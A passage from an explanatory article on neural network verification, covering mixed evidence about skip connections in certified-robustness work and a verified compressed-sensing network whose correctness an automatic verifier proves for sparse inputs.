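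But the popularity of CNN-7 is weak evidence that skip connections do harm. Researchers use a standard architecture to compare training methods, which doesn't require showing that it is the best one. The few direct comparisons have mixed results. The residual network of Wong and colleagues did slightly better than their plain ones, while the plain network of Xu, Shi and colleagues did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on Tiny ImageNet. Neither study isolated the effect of the skip connections or used the newer training methods.

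### A task that needed skip connections

A proof of robustness shows that a network's answer doesn't change, but that answer may still be wrong. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing*, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) chose a task with an exact definition of correctness and proved that their networks solve it for every valid input. They believe this is the first time an automatic verifier has proved that networks trained for a precise computational task are correct.

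The task is to reconstruct a list of n numbers, most of them zero, from fewer than n measurements, each a weighted sum of the numbers. The network has to identify which entries are nonzero, and linear algebra then gives their values. Bunel and colleagues fix the number of nonzero entries in advance and require each to lie between a small positive limit and 1.

The network has several fully connected ReLU layers, and a skip connection links the first layer to each hidden layer. These connections give every layer direct access to the measurements, whereas those in a ResNet go around individual blocks. Bunel and colleagues report that the connections were critical to the network's correctness in all but the easiest settings. This finding is about what the network could learn to compute and does not show that skip connections made the proof easier.

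For each entry, the verifier has to prove that the network's output is positive whenever the entry is nonzero and negative whenever the entry is zero. It uses auto_LiRPA's backward substitution, but the last step differs because the input set is not a box. Five nonzero entries can be arranged in a list of 50 numbers in more than two million ways, and checking each arrangement separately would take too long.

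However, the minimum of a linear function over all the patterns is easy to find. Suppose the coefficients are 2, −1, 3 and −4, exactly two entries are nonzero, and the small limit is 0.1. A nonzero entry contributes least at 0.1 if its coefficient is positive and at 1 if its coefficient is negative. The smallest contributions are 0.2, −1, 0.3 and −4, and the minimum is the sum of the two lowest, −5. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by fixing which entries are nonzero.

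This approach worked for lists of up to 50 numbers. It also worked when some measurements recorded only whether a sum exceeded a threshold, a setting for which traditional algorithms have no comparable guarantee. In that setting, the measurements do not determine the exact values, and the proof covers only the positions of the nonzero entries.
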